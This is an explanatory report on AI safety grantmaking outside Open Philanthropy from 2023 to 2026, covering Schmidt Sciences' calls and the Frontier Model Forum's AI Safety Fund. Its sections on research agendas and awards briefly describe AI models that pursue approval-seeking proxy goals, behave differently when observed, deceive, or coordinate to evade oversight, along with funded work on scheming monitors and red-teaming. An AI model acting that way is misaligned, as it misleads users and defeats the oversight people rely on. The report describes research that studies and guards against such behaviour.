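# AI safety grants beyond Open Philanthropy, 2023 to 2025: Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and the UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants

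## Why applicants look for money beyond Open Philanthropy

AI companies, governments and philanthropists fund research on AI safety, meaning work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has dominated the philanthropic funding for a decade. It finds and recommends grants, and most of the money it directs belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had given over $4 billion across all causes with Tuna and Moskovitz, and that it wanted to work with many more donors.

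Open Philanthropy and several smaller grantmakers are known in the field as EA funders because they grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find where money does the most good. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many of them to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Between 2023 and 2025, three programmes opened with other backers: the foundation Schmidt Sciences, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and the UK government. How much these programmes matter to an applicant depends on the drawbacks of relying on Open Philanthropy.

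### How concentrated the money is

In late 2024 Benjamin Todd, who had just helped recommend grants for SFF, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. For organisations that Good Ventures is willing to support, Todd put its share at "often 80%". Both numbers are an insider's guesses.

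The best running tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a platform for public grant proposals, so its table also includes Manifund itself. The editors often revise the bulletin's estimates, and these figures come from the version of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Open to applications, 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Some calls |
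| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | No |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | ~$15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | No |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | ~$10M | Yes |
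| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2M | $4M | Yes |

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the roughly $566 million in the 2025 column and 54% of the about $1.85 billion in the 2026 column. These percentages are rough. Some money is counted twice (Coefficient funds BlueDot, for instance), and Coefficient's 2025 row includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. That fund's published total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million in the second half of September 2026, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified grants. Several of the 2026 figures are targets, and Longview's comes from hiring materials it has since taken down.

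The drop from 72% to 54% also helps applicants less than it appears to. The other funders expect to give about $850 million in 2026, but $710 million of that is from the six that had neither a general application nor an open call on 1 November. Those six mostly find grantees themselves or occasionally open a call. The remaining funders expect to give about $140 million that is open to applicants they don't already know, and some of that is also Moskovitz's money. He is providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round.

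### The case for a second funder

The most obvious risk is that the donor changes its mind. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes, worth less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, because working across so many areas had overstretched its leaders. The foundation stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision was not a judgment on the value of the work. Even a cut of that size can remove most of one grantee's budget. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities reports losing the funder behind much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. It also reports, more speculatively, a significant loss for research on digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally.

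In the comments on *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz wrote that the main constraints were attention and reputation rather than money. He thought work on digital minds, for example, encouraged people to think that AI safety is about "Terminator scenarios". Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone depended on Open Philanthropy for part of its budget, thought this judgement badly wrong. He also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged attempts to build grant rounds for other donors. But the two agreed that having Good Ventures as sole funder was a problem, and Moskovitz wrote that it was creating "a variety of second order problems".

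On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that Good Ventures was open to digital minds work again and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. A digital minds researcher could therefore have seen the field's largest funder withdraw and return within about sixteen months, though nothing in the research itself explained either decision.

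Some applicants need a second funder rather than just wanting one as a hedge. By late 2024, according to Todd, Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, "post-alignment" topics such as digital sentience, the rationality community around the forum LessWrong, and outreach to high schools. Many think tanks outside the United States also avoided its funding because they did not want to appear under American influence. Todd guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic capital and faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that year's SFF round. Berger's update has since reopened some of the categories Good Ventures had dropped, so Todd's list is out of date.

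Policy groups have a separate problem because their funders affect how far people trust them. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made this argument in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025). A right-of-centre group benefits from funders its audience recognises as right-of-centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European funders. Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees also want only a minority of their budget to come from any single source. If a grantee keeps to such a limit, a dollar from elsewhere can allow it to accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. Having several funders helps a laboratory scientist much less than it helps a think tank.

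The same essay concedes that Open Philanthropy has blind spots. It says the funder had been slow to act on its own view that better AI models were raising the returns to technical safety research, was now "playing catch-up", and was glad that AISTOF had been funding such work independently. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, had written earlier that a shortage of technical grantmakers held back its technical safety grants, although the team had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. The shortage persists. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient hiring post, describes tens of billions of dollars waiting on a tiny number of advisers. If that is right, a rejection or a long silence from the largest funder is fairly weak evidence that a project is bad, and a second opinion is useful even from a small funder.

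### The case against

Most larger organisations can't diversify their funding because so much of the available money comes from Open Philanthropy. *Funding diversification for mid-large EA organizations*, a forum post from about two years after the collapse of the FTX crypto exchange (briefly the other major source of EA money), finds that Open Philanthropy provided 89% of EA giving across all causes in 2023. Grantees must therefore get 89% of their money from it on average, so if one organisation reduces its share to 50%, others must get more than 89%. Organisations with budgets below about $500,000 can diversify because they barely affect the average. The post calls this basically impossible for those with budgets above $5 million.

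That holds only if EA organisations raise money solely from EA donors, which the post openly assumes for simplicity. A science foundation, a company or a government adds money from outside that pool. Some organisations have managed to combine funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports commitments during 2025 to FAR.AI, a technical safety non-profit, from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, a Georgetown University research centre and the Frontier Model Forum's fund. FAR.AI was already well known and had staff to write the applications, so its success is not much of a guide for a postdoc.

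Outside money also takes more work to get. Commenters on the diversification post, several of whom favoured trying, warned that winning over a funder from outside EA may take years of relationship-building, which takes time away from the work, and that a new donor can pull an organisation's priorities towards its own. Small open rounds are quicker but attract many applicants. Manifund reports that one that closed in July 2026 paid out $1 million to 33 projects from 581 applications, about $30,000 each. A fund for research on corrigibility (roughly, whether an AI system accepts correction) gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

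The terms can also be restrictive. A $5 million fund from the data company Mercor accepts only applicants in the United States or Britain, and pays their institutions rather than the researchers. The Foresight Institute's latest call required grantees to open-source everything they produced.

A second funder is not necessarily steadier, either. SFF's 2026 round caused delays and what its chief executive called "confusion and uncertainty". In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation because it objected to the grantee's public statements.

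Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been growing fast. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course to commit over $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Someone whose work fits Coefficient's taste therefore has less reason to spend a month on another funder's forms than in 2024.

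Nearly everything written in favour of diversification is addressed to donors. Todd was advising people on where to give. The October 2025 essay invites anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. Its best-known figure, that outside donors can fund work 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, doesn't help a researcher decide where to apply. The little published advice for applicants consists mostly of directories such as Manifund's, which list who takes applications and how. It rarely discusses whether seeking a second funder is worth the effort.

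The donors' arguments are strong for an organisation with a payroll, a policy group that needs to look independent, or anyone working on a topic that Good Ventures avoids. They are weak for a doctoral student who needs computing time for one project, because the student can take the first suitable offer and will have finished before any change in donor strategy matters.

### How an EA grant gets made

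Open Philanthropy's early 2025 call for technical safety research is a good baseline for comparison because its terms were unusually explicit. It was a request for proposals (RFP), in which a funder publicly states what it will pay for, how much it will pay, and when applications are due. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) planned for roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas, starred the ones staff most wanted to fund, and marked a few where the standard for funding would be high.

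Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks. If the answer was encouraging, it asked for a full proposal covering the research plan, organisation, timeline and budget, and recommended sending it within six weeks. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough for a decision. Larger grants required further discussion of the grantmaker's concerns. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide about two months after receiving the full proposal, with legal checks before any payment. An applicant who took the full six weeks would therefore wait about four months from first contact to decision.

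Grants ran from about $50,000 to $5 million. The smallest could pay for cloud computing or for API credits, which buy access to commercial AI models. Others paid salaries on a single project for six months to two years, gave general support to an existing non-profit, or helped start a new academic lab or research organisation. Graduate students could apply, and applicants didn't have to be sure they would accept a grant.

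The tightest condition was that Open Philanthropy capped overheads at 10% of direct costs. Overheads, also called indirect costs, are the buildings, administration and other general expenses of the university, company or charity that employs the researcher and receives the grant. Universities often charge far more than 10%, so Open Philanthropy said in the call that it might route the grant through a university's gift office if the university waives overheads on donations.

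The deadline for Coefficient Giving's technical safety call was 15 April 2025, with a grace period mainly for applicants whom staff had asked to revise. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) credits the call with helping to more than triple its technical safety giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made over 200 such grants. The 2025 total includes grants from outside the call. No technical call has replaced it. On 1 November 2026, Manifund listed open Coefficient calls only for building the field, for programmes and events, and for Project Tailwind, which looks for founders of new organisations and starts at $200,000. A researcher who wanted $80,000 for a year of experiments had no obvious call to apply to.

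The Long-Term Future Fund used to serve people like that. It started in 2017 within the Centre for Effective Altruism and typically gave between $5,000 and $200,000, often to individuals with no host organisation. Applicants could submit a form at any time of year without an introduction. Part-time managers, who spent most of their week on research, policy or running organisations, judged the applications. Over its life the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but recorded 20 in 2025.

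The fund closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers had other work they thought more valuable, and the post *Closing the LTFF* (2026) gives legal friction as another reason. Grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy were often the ones its author most wanted to make, but they also created the most legal risk for the Centre. About $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million is going to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new pooled round that Habryka set up.

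The rest seeds a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and takes applications all year. Its grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. The stated response time is six to eight weeks, though longer waits are possible, per the application form. By 1 November 2026, the fund had not published any grants.

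## Schmidt Sciences' AI safety science programme

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade, and his wife Wendy founded the non-profit Schmidt Sciences in 2024. It funds research through five centres: AI and advanced computing, astrophysics and space, biosciences, climate, and "science systems", which supports scientists across many disciplines. AI safety is a small part of this. Schmidt Sciences started its AI safety programme with $10 million in February 2025, slightly less than the $11 million it gave that December to bring AI to humanities research. According to its *News and Updates*, it awarded $45 million for research on the carbon cycle in October 2025, $33 million for an account of the world's fresh water in March 2026, and $26 million for putting climate models to use in August 2026.

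The Schmidts' money doesn't depend on what Good Ventures decides, but a foundation with this many interests could drop a programme of this size without much disruption. So far, Schmidt Sciences has instead raised the largest award it advertises from $500,000 in 2025 to more than $5 million in 2026, and its *2025 Impact Report* named the programme among the milestones of the foundation's second year. It also helps pay for two funds that other organisations run, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and the UK-led Alignment Project, which it joined in July 2025.

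### The first cohort

The programme, then called AI Safety Science, began with $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) describes their common purpose as finding better technical methods for testing and evaluating large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The programme also offered computing power from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and access to OpenAI's models through its API. Schmidt Sciences thought university researchers lacked the resources to contribute, and for some labs the computing power may have mattered as much as the money.

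*SAFE-AI* (2024), Schmidt Sciences' research agenda from the previous September, begins by criticising benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, because their scientific basis was rarely clear and new models quickly outgrew them. Many of the agenda's questions follow from these problems. How can an evaluator detect that a model is answering from memory because the test questions were in its training data, even when someone has reworded them? When do results from a small model carry over to a larger one? If one language model grades another, how can evaluators check that the grader is accurate?

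Three of the best-known recipients hold very different views on AI. Yoshua Bengio, of the Mila institute in Quebec, is one of the field's founders and has become prominent for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Zico Kolter, of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the board of OpenAI. Arvind Narayanan, of Princeton, co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. The programme can support all three because better tests are useful whichever of them is right. It has also funded people already well established in AI safety, such as Owain Evans and David Krueger, both listed in Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees*.

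Schmidt Sciences doesn't seem to have published how it chose the 27 projects, or a maximum award or overhead rule for that round. It announced the cohort without giving the number of applicants or the size of each grant. It promised "additional calls for proposals", which suggests there had already been one. The overhead cap was probably 10%, because a month later Schmidt Sciences applied that limit to "any project that we fund".

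Two awards at the University of Illinois suggest that Schmidt Sciences did not apply its agenda strictly. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, reports that Kang was to build benchmarks of how well AI agents, meaning models that can act through software tools, carry out complex cyberattacks. The agenda had ruled out research on cyber capabilities and other catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons. Adams also reports that Li was to build a virtual environment in which red-teaming algorithms, programs that probe a system for weaknesses, evaluate models and agents automatically. The agenda had ruled out automated red-teaming because it counted as engineering rather than basic science.

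Li's project also covers how much access to a model an evaluator needs for different levels of evaluation, a question that fits the agenda well. An outside tester who can only send prompts and read answers may miss things that someone with access to the model's internals would catch. Schmidt Sciences had also called the agenda a draft it expected to revise, so it may have changed its mind about the exclusions. Either way, a researcher whose topic is on an exclusion list should probably email the programme before giving up.

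At least one paper from the programme had appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS by the end of 2025, according to Schmidt Sciences' *2025 report publications*.

### The spring 2025 call

The next round is much better documented. In March 2025, Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) invited proposals on reasoning models, which were then new. Inference-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers, rather than during training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use more of it, typically by working through a problem in a written "chain of thought" before they answer. Safety researchers can monitor that text, but it is only useful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Applicants had to name the most critical safety problem or opportunity these models had created and explain how they would address it.

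Applicants first had to submit an expression of interest of up to 500 words, with an estimated budget, by 30 April. Schmidt Sciences planned to invite full proposals in May for projects lasting 12 to 18 months and costing up to $500,000. It wanted teams that could start in the third quarter of the year, and its criteria included applicants' track records. It particularly encouraged collaborations outside North America and Western Europe and didn't require an American partner.

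The process was similar to that of Open Philanthropy's technical call, which had closed fifteen days earlier. Someone working on reasoning models could have applied to both with little extra writing. But Schmidt Sciences was funding only one research area, and its ceiling was a tenth of Open Philanthropy's.

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists twenty projects from this round. One examines whether monitoring chains of thought will significantly improve safety. Another looks for Hawthorne effects in reasoning models, meaning changes in behaviour when they are observed. At $500,000 each, the twenty would total $10 million, but the real total is probably lower. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study motivated reasoning in language models, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award*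 (2026), and her project closely resembles one of the twenty titles. Manifund estimates that Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million in 2025. This matches the first cohort alone, so the estimate may exclude this round.

### The 2026 research agenda

By 2026 Schmidt Sciences had renamed the programme Science of Trustworthy AI and widened it well beyond testing. The new agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), is mainly about misalignment, where a system doesn't behave as people intended.

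Schmidt Sciences distinguishes two causes. Misspecification means that the training objective fails to capture what people want. Underspecification means that many solutions satisfy the objective on the training data, and the model learns one that fails when conditions change. The agenda uses "goal" for whatever a system reliably steers towards across contexts, judged by its behaviour. This avoids assuming that a model has plans or wants anything. One of the agenda's research questions is whether "goal" is a useful way to predict a model's behaviour.

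The agenda has three aims. The first is to characterise and forecast misalignment, including in models that show no problems in ordinary tests. Suppose a model learns to seek users' approval when its developers wanted it to be helpful. The two goals may produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later, when a user would approve of a bad answer. Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to find out when training produces such proxy goals, whether anyone can detect them inside the model, and how the risks grow as models get larger and use more computing power.

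The second aim is better measurements and interventions. An evaluation should have construct validity (it measures the property it is supposed to measure) and predictive validity (its results predict behaviour in real use). It should also stay informative once developers start optimising for it. Interventions should change what a model learns, not only what it says, and should keep working in new settings.

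The third aim concerns work that people can't check directly, because the AI is better at the task than its supervisor. A weaker supervisor might still be able to check the work by splitting the task into pieces that are easy to verify, or by having two models debate. Most research on such methods had been theoretical, and Schmidt Sciences wants experiments that show when they work and when they fail. This part of the agenda also covers risks from groups of AI agents, such as agents coordinating to evade oversight.

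This is a big change from 2024, when the agenda excluded new methods for making models safer. It is also much closer to what EA funders have supported for years, and Schmidt Sciences advertised the call on LessWrong. Alignment researchers can therefore submit much the same proposal to a second funder. The programme is less useful to people whose subjects EA funders neglect. For example, it doesn't fund research aimed at advocating a particular policy or law, so the think tanks that most need an independent funder can't use it for that work.

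### Size and selection

The call had two tiers, both for projects of one to three years, and closed on 17 May 2026. Tier 1 offered up to $1 million. Tier 2 offered $1 million to $5 million or more, and Schmidt Sciences was most interested in ambitious proposals at that level. It gave preference to collaborations between several lead researchers and labs. For Tier 2, it also gave priority to projects that the person in charge could show were a main focus of their work.

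Staff and outside reviewers judged proposals on fit with the agenda, rigour, potential impact, feasibility, team and cost. Schmidt Sciences also published common reasons for rejection, including the lack of a core focus, vague methods ("we will explore...") and failure to state what anyone would learn if the project failed. It warned against proposing a new benchmark without a credible argument that the benchmark measures something real. This probably rules out many proposals, since new benchmarks are often proposed in this field.

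Schmidt Sciences may not make many large awards. Manifund expects it to give $20 million in 2026. If that figure means total commitments, it would cover four projects at $5 million each and nothing else. Schmidt Sciences could fund more if the figure counts only the first year's payments.

### Who can apply, and on what terms

Universities, national laboratories, research institutes and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply. Companies could take part but not lead. The recipient had to be a charity with American 501(c)(3) tax status or a foreign equivalent, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A new organisation could apply without that status if it obtained it by the final stage of selection.

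The call invited "individual researchers", but its eligibility rules list only individuals at universities or research institutions. An unaffiliated researcher would at least have needed an eligible organisation to receive the money, which the Long-Term Future Fund did not require. Schmidt Sciences' later call on multi-agent safety explicitly allows independent researchers to apply if they find a fiscal sponsor (a charity that receives and manages the money for them) or join an eligible non-profit before the award is final. Schmidt Sciences would probably have accepted the same arrangements for the Trustworthy AI call, but its published answers don't cover the case.

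Schmidt Sciences caps overheads at 10% of the total award, or $100,000 of a $1 million award. Open Philanthropy's cap was slightly tighter, at 10% of direct costs, which would have allowed $90,000 on $900,000 of direct costs. The difference is small, so a university that refused Open Philanthropy's terms will probably refuse these too.

Schmidt Sciences prefers to make gifts, which use a simple letter instead of a contract and require less reporting. Some universities also waive overheads on gifts. Schmidt Sciences doesn't require co-funding, and the money can pay for doctoral students, postdocs, equipment and cloud computing. Applicants could also ask to use Schmidt Sciences' computing resources instead of taking money for compute.

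Schmidt Sciences pays for multi-year projects one year at a time. Each later gift depends on the project's progress and reports, and Schmidt Sciences says that later years "are not assured". Recipients of a three-year award can reasonably expect money for the second and third years, but the lack of a guarantee makes it harder to offer a postdoc a three-year contract. Where the law or a university's rules require the whole salary up front, as in France, Schmidt Sciences can pay several years in advance.

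The service NGOSource must certify that each foreign institution is equivalent to an American charity. This can take up to 90 days, and Schmidt Sciences pays the fee. Because of American tax rules, Schmidt Sciences also advises foreign recipients to use other money, where they can, for travel to the United States, which for a machine learning lab can include trips to the main conferences.

### The interpretability pilot and the multi-agent call

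Schmidt Sciences ran a separate pilot in 2026 for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It offered $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years, with a deadline of 26 May. The pilot sought methods to detect deceptive behaviour and steer models away from it. Schmidt Sciences defines deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best.

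The tools have to beat baselines that don't use the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. This demanding condition is sensible because looking inside a model adds nothing if questioning it or reading its output catches as many lies. Schmidt Sciences also welcomed negative results showing that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability.

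The definition is awkwardly circular, since someone has to know what the model represents as true before they can tell whether a detector works. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a contest that may get around this. Red teams compete against blue teams, who have to uncover deceptive behaviours without knowing in advance what they are. If the red teams know the answers, the contest is a fairer test than a benchmark that the tool's designers have already seen. Schmidt Sciences said signs of meaningful progress might lead to a much larger investment.

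Schmidt Sciences runs the Cooperative AI Foundation's multi-agent call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, and backs it alongside the foundation, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British research agency ARIA. The call offered up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for larger projects, and focused on interactions between agents deployed by different people or companies. Schmidt Sciences ruled out work on the safety of single agents and studies of simple games that don't carry over to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

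| Round | Award size | Length | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort | about $370,000 on average | not published | not published | 27 projects |
| Inference-time compute | up to $500,000 | 12–18 months | 30 April 2025 | 20 projects |
| Trustworthy AI, Tier 1 | up to $1M | 1–3 years | 17 May 2026 | decisions due summer 2026 |
| Trustworthy AI, Tier 2 | $1M to $5M or more | 1–3 years | 17 May 2026 | decisions due summer 2026 |
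| Interpretability pilot | $300,000–$1M | 1–3 years | 26 May 2026 | decisions due summer 2026 |
| Multi-agent safety | up to $1M | 1–2 years | 8 August 2026 | decisions due autumn 2026 |

### The awards due in summer 2026

Schmidt Sciences doesn't appear to have announced the winners of the Trustworthy AI call or the interpretability pilot. In mid-September its programme page still listed only the two 2025 cohorts. In mid-November its home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, had news of 28 new fellows in AI2050 (its fellowship for research on beneficial AI) and another $10 million for AI in the humanities, but no awards from either call.

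Schmidt Sciences may have made its decisions on time and told the winners privately, and Caliskan's lab announced a 2025 award only in April 2026. But outsiders can't yet tell how many Tier 2 awards Schmidt Sciences made, or whether the money went to new people or to the groups that EA funders already support. On 1 November Manifund listed no open Schmidt Sciences call, so new applicants have to wait for the next one.

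## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

Schmidt Sciences is also a donor to the AI Safety Fund (AISF), through which AI companies help pay outsiders to test their models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the fund on 25 October 2023, three months after launching the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable AI. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024.

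The fund began with over $10 million. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the money came from the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, although the Packard Foundation had not yet formally committed its share. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the total at $12 million and lists Schmidt Sciences in place of Eric Schmidt. Neither document breaks the total down by donor, so the companies' share is unclear. Tallinn is also SFF's main donor, so the AISF was never entirely separate from EA funding.

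Earlier in 2023 the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their AI systems. The Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise and planned to spend the money mainly on new evaluations and red-teaming techniques. Because the companies were paying for scrutiny of their own products, they chose an outside body, the Meridian Institute, to run the fund. Meridian is an American non-profit that began in 1997 by working on conflicts over land, air and water.

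### The invited round

The first grants were by invitation. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, explains that they were for "solicited grantees" working on ways to evaluate frontier models. Other researchers could fill in a form to register their interest. Inviting applicants let the fund make its first awards within about six months of its launch, but it also favoured people the fund already knew about.

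Twelve recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each. The fund promised to publish their names on its website in July 2024, but the Forum names only two AISF grantees with finished projects in its annual report, SecureBio (for the Virology Capabilities Test) and Nemesys Insights (for Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark Generation). There doesn't seem to be a public list of individual amounts. Both projects had finished by the Forum's June 2025 *Latest from the FMF*, months before the second round of awards, so their grants almost certainly came from the first round.

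### Applying in the winter of 2024

The fund opened calls on cybersecurity and biosecurity on 18 November 2024, with proposals due on 20 January 2025. Applicants had one week to send questions, and the fund planned to post its answers on 9 December. A third call, on AI agents and ways to authenticate AI-generated media, ran from 16 December to 31 January.

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity each offered $350,000 to $600,000 for a project lasting a year or less. The fund hoped to support eight to ten projects across the two subjects. Its *RFP* (2024) on agents gave no minimum and capped budgets at $500,000. Applicants to the cybersecurity and biosecurity calls, both from November, had to plan to spend at least $350,000 within a year, which means a small team. Grants under Open Philanthropy's technical call, which opened around the same time,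 started at about $50,000.

Projects had to concern frontier models, and the cybersecurity and agent calls required versions that companies had already deployed. The biosecurity call also allowed work on applications of frontier models and on specialist biology tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a model could qualify without being the best on the market. The deployment rule excluded small models that academics train for their own experiments. It also excluded unreleased company models, so the companies were paying outsiders to examine products after launch, when they are harder to change.

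University labs, non-profits, independent researchers and "for-profit mission-driven entities" could all apply. "Independent" may not have meant unaffiliated, because the AI Safety Fund elsewhere described its grantees as independent researchers affiliated with universities, research institutions, NGOs and social enterprises. All eleven winners were organisations. An applicant without a host organisation would have had good reason to ask about eligibility during the question period.

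Reviewers scored proposals on eight criteria, for which the fund published no weights:

- **Impact:** whether the results would improve safety in real use.
- **Feasibility:** a timeline with milestones, and a plan for likely problems.
- **Relevance:** a direct connection to frontier models and to existing research.
- **Peer review:** a plan for getting feedback and having other scientists validate the findings.
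- **Technical qualifications:** degrees, publications and past projects.
- **Ethics:** safety protocols, including what the team would do with an unexpected and sensitive discovery.
- **Equity:** how the project would advance diversity in the research community.
- **Accessibility:** open-source release, unless the applicant could justify restricting access.

Despite its qualifications criterion, the fund was open to people without a track record if their project was well scoped and promising, and it suggested that they name experienced advisers. The accessibility criterion was awkward for anyone building a test of dangerous knowledge, because the test itself might be sensitive. SecureBio's benchmark went to safety teams, regulators and academics, but in December 2025 Nemesys's benchmark was still awaiting a hazard review before release.

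Applicants also had to confirm beforehand that they could sign the fund's standard grant agreement, which at a university usually means involving the legal office. They could let the fund pass a strong proposal to other philanthropists, so one application might reach several donors. None of the three calls mentions a limit on overheads, although the grant agreement may have contained one.

### Odds and waiting time

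The Forum announced eleven awards on 11 December 2025, chosen from over 100 proposals across the three calls. The success rate was just under 11%, roughly twice that of the Manifund round that closed in July 2026. The awards totalled more than $5.2 million, or about $470,000 each. Expected funding per proposal was therefore up to about $50,000, which justifies a few weeks of writing. But the calls had no expression-of-interest stage, so about nine in ten applicants wrote a full proposal and received no funding. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences rejected many applicants after a page or so.

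The announcement came more than ten months after the deadlines. Winners may have heard sooner, since funders often tell recipients privately and settle contracts before publishing their names. The Frontier Model Forum dates the awards to November 2025, nine to ten months after the deadlines, whereas Open Philanthropy's process took about four months. The change of management in the middle of the year probably caused some of the delay. An organisation that needed to pay salaries in the spring of 2025 could not have planned around the AI Safety Fund's money.

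### The eleven recipients

| Project | Recipient |
|---|---|
| AI-driven Detection of Protein Mimetic Biothreats with BioSentinel | California Institute of Technology |
| Automated Red-Teaming for Biosecurity Risks | Faculty AI |
| Pioneering AI-Driven Experimental Design | FutureHouse |
| Evaluations to Assess Agent AIs' Execution of Tasks That Could Enable Large-scale Harm | SecureBio |
| Evaluating AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Operations | Morgan State University |
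| ICS Benchmark and Human Uplift Study | Nemesys Insights |
| Cybersecurity Risk Evaluations of AI Agents with Computer Interaction Capabilities | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Building black box scheming monitors for Frontier AI agents | Apollo Research |
| Scalable, Decentralized Oversight for Multi-Agent Networks | Institute for Decentralized AI |
| Analyzing the Emergent Role of Sanctioning in Regulating Multi-Agent LLM Systems | University of Toronto |
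| Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models | FAR.AI |

The Frontier Model Forum published these titles but not the size of each grant or the lead researchers' names. It listed synthetic content as a subject of the calls, but no title mentions it.

Some recipients already had money from funders that applicants might want an alternative to. FAR.AI, SecureBio and Apollo Research had all received Open Philanthropy grants. The University of Illinois had a Schmidt Sciences award for Daniel Kang's benchmarks of AI agents in cyberattacks, a subject close to that of its AISF project. SecureBio and Nemesys had each received an earlier AISF grant.

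The fund gave these groups useful extra income, but their awards are weak evidence that it finds people EA funders miss. Morgan State, Toronto and the Institute for Decentralized AI may be better examples.

### From Meridian to the Forum

All three calls described the AISF as "independent of its funders" and stated that critical views of those funders would not rule out an award. Meridian's role made this credible because Meridian had no AI products to protect and had an advisory committee of outside experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience.

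On 12 May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was winding down (the Forum dates the announcement to June). It blamed its financial crisis on a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding environment for American non-profits. It laid off most of its staff and looked for other organisations to take on its projects. It had planned to finish by the end of September, but the Meridian Institute's *About Meridian* gives July as the month it closed. The fund had relied on a single contractor, Meridian, for its independence, and nobody seems to have arranged for another outside body to take over, though none of this suggests that the AI companies wanted Meridian gone.

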